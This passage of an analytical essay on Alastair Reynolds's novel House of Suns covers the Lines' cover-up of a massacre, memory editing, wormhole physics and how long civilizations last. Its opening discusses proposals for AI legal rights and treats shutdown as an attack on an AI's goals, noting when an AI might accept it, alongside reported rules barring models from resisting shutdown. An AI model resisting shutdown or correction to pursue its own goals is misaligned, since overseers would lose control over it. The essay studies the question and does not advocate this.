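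A legal right not to be switched off would not reliably help. It works only if humans can give the AIs more than 1,000 points and still keep more than 3,000, which is possible when a lone attacker's prize is 5,000 but not when it is 3,999. Humans might also withdraw the right later. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can, because repeated trade could make peace worth more than victory. They concede that a very powerful AI might need nothing from humans, which seems to be true of the First Machines at the end of the novel.

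Barnett (2024) wrote in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a forum post about an early version, that the early version matched many of his own thoughts. *Beyond Control*, another forum post, uses the argument to warn that relying on control alone may be unstable. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, argues the opposite about AI rights in general, that they would make AIs much harder to align and contain.

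Microsoft's draft code of conduct bars its own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Unlike the Lines' weapon, which was secret and lethal, this rule is public, and the company can reverse a shutdown if it keeps a copy of the model.

Shutdown can still be a threat. Salib and Goldstein count it as an attack when it keeps an AI from pursuing its goals, as happens when a company permanently replaces a model. An AI with goals of its own would have more reason to accept a shutdown if it knew when the shutdown would end and who could make it permanent.

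## Hiding a crime for millions of years

### Erasing the memory

The passage of time made it easier for the Lines to hide the extermination of the First Machines. Most planetary civilizations in the novel die out too soon to pass down a memory for millions of years, and their ruins decay. According to a passage on Goodreads, everything leaves a small stain on eternity, "a mark that time would eventually erase". The conspirators therefore had to worry mainly about a few long-lived witnesses, such as the Vigilance, ancient posthumans like Valmik, and the Lines themselves.

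According to SuperSummary, the Lines erased the evidence at successive reunions. When a Line cuts an event from the strands pooled there, the event disappears from everyone's copy. The erasure presumably took several reunions because latecomers and private copies kept bringing the event back.

Shatterlings often edit their memories. According to TV Tropes, most carry an abridged version of their past because keeping all their memories would change their personalities. Before the 32nd reunion, Campion and Purslane prepare to falsify their strands to hide their love affair (Suciu, 2008). The Lines did the same on a larger scale to hide a massacre. In a review for Worlds Without End, Nymeria (2016) sees the erasure of the crime as an attempt to erase the guilt as well.

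Information that has left the Line is much harder to remove. Nymeria observes that knowledge has become the currency of the galaxy. Travellers therefore copy it wherever they go, and nobody can recall a fact once it has been traded. In Reynolds's opening chapter, Campion tries to sell data to the Centaurs and finds that they already have the most valuable items. Another Gentian shatterling had visited them 11,000 years earlier, and a member of Marcellin Line 2,000 years earlier.

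Somebody therefore had to remember the crime to keep everyone else from discovering it, and this was the job of the House of Suns. According to TV Tropes, the people responsible for the weapon founded the House. It recruited from more than one Line. Galingale is a Gentian, and Grilse, one of the ambushers captured by the survivors, is a rogue Marcellin. The ambushers used Homunculus weapons, which Marcellin Line had supposedly destroyed ages before.

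The arrangement had a weakness, because ordinary members of Gentian Line had forgotten what one of their own stardams contained and didn't know it needed guarding. Purslane also didn't know that her ship carried the device for opening it, a string of brass spheres like the one Campion uses to repair the Centaurs' stardam.

### How the secret came out

The Vigilance held information about Andromeda that pointed to the First Machines, but its curators did not see what this meant. TV Tropes describes the Vigilance as an enormous swarm of structures around a star, run by curators who can grow as large as starships. The oversight is believable, because curators who collect everything can't study all of it, and beings who stay awake for millions of years have trouble checking their oldest data. The Vigilance's ban on machines also kept out the visitors with the best reason to ask about earlier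 ones.

The clue that Galingale recognised in Campion's strand seems to have come from a conversation with a curator about the Absence. Sharing memories had once helped the Lines erase the crime, but it now worked against the House of Suns because hundreds of people carried the clue. Campion's later decision to delete his strand made little difference. According to SuperSummary, Cyphel offers on Neume to reconstruct it from fragments that other survivors remember, and Galingale murders her.

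The House of Suns waited 200,000 years, until the next reunion, to attack Gentian Line. Between reunions, the Line's members are scattered across a galaxy 90,000 light-years wide, and hunting them one at a time would have given the others a chance to hide. With more than 800 dead and 52 survivors on Neume, the Line must have had more than 850 members before the attack. It had therefore lost fewer than 150 of its original thousand in over six million years, less than a fifth of the number killed in the attack.

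The attack also draws attention to the secret. For 200,000 years, no other Gentian had noticed anything important in Campion's strand, but the survivors start to investigate it because somebody has tried to kill them all and Grilse blames Campion. Cadence and Cascade learn of the crime anyway. Each new murder gives the House of Suns something else to hide. As Cyphel falls from the tower, she moves her rings from one hand to the other to show that somebody pushed her. This clue and what Grilse said under interrogation identify Galingale as the traitor.

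### What Palatial means

The crime also survived in the Line's memories of Abigail's childhood. Palatial, the game she plays with a boy from another rich family, works by scanning the players' brains. Players can take over characters' minds, but can only move between characters in small steps of social rank, for instance from a peasant to a blacksmith and then to an armourer. The game began as a military training program, and an early version was so immersive that soldiers forgot who they were, as Abigail nearly does.

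Reynolds told Mallozzi's readers in 2010 that the extermination has become mixed into the Line's memory of a real incident from Abigail's childhood. The game's Ghost Soldiers were added later, as was the part of the boy that comes from the First Machines' representative. One reader asked when the boy's name had been edited out of her memory. Reynolds replied that she did not want to remember it, because "it would have unlocked the rest of those suppressed memories".

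Reynolds had been reluctant to discuss any of this in public, for fear of seeming to explain his own book. Some readers needed an explanation, though. The reviewer at Futureboy, a Substack newsletter, understood what had happened only after finding one by Reynolds on Reddit.

Campion and Purslane both remember Abigail's childhood as their own, so they presumably share the same false version of it. The Vector review suggests that the thirty years Abigail is kept a child could represent the thirty or so circuits before the Line starts to grow up. This reading is ingenious, but Reynolds did not mention it, and the number may be a coincidence.

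The main clue is on page 452, where a character, Purslane as far as Reynolds could recall, says that a suppressed memory may stay closed to both conscious and unconscious recall, but that more probably "the memory finds expression elsewhere". This is close to Freud's theory of repression, which psychologists still argue about. It also fits awkwardly with the technology in the book, since a cleanly deleted memory shouldn't come back. The plot makes more sense if the editing removed the facts but left some of the guilt, which then became attached to an older story.

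Hartland, in Strange Horizons, takes the novel to mean that recovering one's memory is a duty to oneself and that any repression of the truth ends in violence, though he admits this reading is simplistic. The ambush supports it, but Cadence and Cascade turn to violence because they have learned the truth, and humans and the Machine People lived in peace for a million years without knowing it. Still, the cover-up left the Lines no chance to tell the Machine People themselves before two robots who wanted a war found out.

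Nymeria asks whether forgetting also implies forgiveness, and thinks the ending barely begins to explore the question. In the plot, the two are separate, since the Lines forgot the crime while the First Machines remembered it and forgave. Forgetting hindered forgiveness, because the shatterlings could not apologize for something they didn't know they had done.

It is harder to say whether the shatterlings are still guilty, but it seems fairer to say that they are responsible than to excuse them, even if blaming them now would feel strange to everyone involved. The philosopher John Locke tied personal identity to consciousness of one's past, and thought it unjust to punish people for acts they could never be conscious of having done. On that view, the shatterlings might be innocent, but anyone with the right equipment could also escape blame by deleting a memory.

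### Why civilizations rarely last

The cover-up depends on a galaxy in which hardly anyone has a long history. Ordinary travel is slower than light, and there are no living aliens to keep their own records. The Priors died out roughly a billion years before humans began collecting the ringworlds they left behind, which Gentian Line uses to build its stardams. Reynolds told Mallozzi's readers that humans could be alone in the real universe too, but that he distrusted anyone certain about it.

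The speed of light makes a large state almost impossible to govern. If a state lasts 5,000 years, its capital can get replies to its messages only from places within 2,500 light-years. That region covers about 0.3% of the area of the galaxy's main disc, and a government at its edge could have only one exchange with the capital in the state's entire history. If replies had to arrive within 50 years, the capital could not govern anything more than 25 light-years away.

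Reviewers disagree about how long societies in the book last. Futureboy says many die out after thousands or tens of thousands of years, while Gizmodo gives half a million. The table shows why the difference matters for a capital at the centre of the disc. Its middle row uses 50,000 years as an example of "tens of thousands".

| Lifetime of the society | Greatest distance for a reply | Share of the disc within reach |
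|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 2,500 light-years | 0.3% |
| 50,000 years | 25,000 light-years | 31% |
| 500,000 years | 250,000 light-years | All of it |

If societies usually lasted half a million years, slow messages alone would not explain why no state unites the galaxy for good. Something else would have to break those societies up.

In the novel's opening chapter, Gentian Line has known the Centaurs for more than eight circuits, or over 1.6 million years, and a forecast gives them an excellent chance of lasting another one or two million. They are the thirteenth form of human to live in their system. The previous twelve shared the remaining 4.8 million years or less, so they averaged under 400,000 years each, even if the system was never empty. The reviewers are probably describing different things, since a people that stays in one system can last far longer than an interstellar empire.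 Campion says the two best strategies for survival are staying put and living like the Lines, away from planets.

One of Mallozzi's readers blamed the collapses on greed, imperialism and fascist ideology, and asked whether the book was a warning. Reynolds answered only that humans could "wise up a little", and that he thought they were slowly getting better at living together. The novel is gloomier about whether good behaviour helps. In a passage Fantasy Literature quotes, the narrator says kind empires "withered and waned as quickly as the hostile ones". But Reynolds takes the rise and fall of empires as a premise and does not try to prove that it would happen.

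The Lines have "found an extension clause" (p. 180, quoted in Hartland). They last so long largely by skipping most of history. Before the ambush, Gentian Line had held 31 reunions of a thousand nights each. If those nights are about as long as Earth's, the Line has spent only 85 years together in over six million. The Vector review notes that the shatterlings' pride in their longevity is partly a delusion. The Lines show how a family might survive for millions of years if it seldom has to govern itself, which is much easier than keeping a busy society stable for that long.

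### Why Andromeda looks dark

The Lines could edit their records but could not remove the Absence from the sky. From the Centaurs' world, it looks like a thumb-sized smudge of darkness. Anyone who worked out that a wormhole had caused it might then ask who had used the wormhole.

Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away. Relativity says that if two events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in the time between them, observers in motion can disagree about which happened first. For an observer moving toward Andromeda at speed *v*, the time between a traveller's departure and arrival is

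t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

Here *t* is the time between the two events for someone at rest in the Milky Way, *x* is the distance, *c* is the speed of light, and γ is a factor very close to 1 at low speeds. If the traveller arrives instantly through a wormhole, *t* is zero. If the observer is moving at a thousandth of the speed of light, *t*′ is then about −2,500 years. For this observer, the traveller reaches Andromeda 2,500 years before leaving home.

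This is odd, but it becomes a contradiction only if news of the journey gets home before the journey begins. In 1988, the physicist Kip Thorne and two colleagues showed that moving one mouth of a wormhole at high speed could create a time difference between its two ends. If a traveller came out in Andromeda three million years before setting off, a light signal sent home would arrive half a million years before the departure, and somebody could use the warning to prevent the trip. The Absence blocks that signal. According to SuperSummary, the Absence works in both directions, so when Campion reaches Andromeda, the stars around him look normal and the Milky Way has gone dark.

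Reynolds had used a similar idea in an earlier short story, "Byrd Land Six", and enlarged it to the size of a galaxy for House of Suns. He told Mallozzi's readers that it was about "as close to magic as you can get", and real physics gives no reason to expect such a screen. A wormhole whose ends stayed synchronized would not need one. The gravity waves that pass through the Absence can carry information, so a civilization that could move stars might use them to send the warning that the darkness is supposed to stop.

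A similar difficulty arises inside the Milky Way. Suciu describes weapons that use a wormhole to pour a star's fire into another system light-years away. He says they are useless for travel because they scramble whatever goes through. But someone could still send a message by switching the fire on and off. If the message arrives faster than light, the book needs a reason why these wormholes don't darken anything.

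### Whether early choices can become permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that choices made this century could have permanent effects. Advanced AI might enforce a constitution indefinitely, because its owners could copy it exactly and it would not age. If star systems turn out to be easy to defend, the first people to claim them might keep them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse include space governance and the treatment of digital minds among the problems that rapid AI progress could soon force people to face.

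Turnover in the novel counts against this kind of permanence. Empires lose whatever they claim, and thirteen kinds of human have lived in the Centaurs' system. But Reynolds's empires do not seem to rely on the incorruptible AI enforcers MacAskill has in mind. The House of Suns comes closer to what worries him, since it pursues the same aim for millions of years, and outsiders who don't know it exists can't persuade it to stop.

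The extermination is a counterexample. A single accident removed the First Machines from the Milky Way, and although some escaped, nobody could bring back the dead or the society they might have built there. An empire has to keep defending its territory, but the Lines did not have to do anything more to make this loss permanent.
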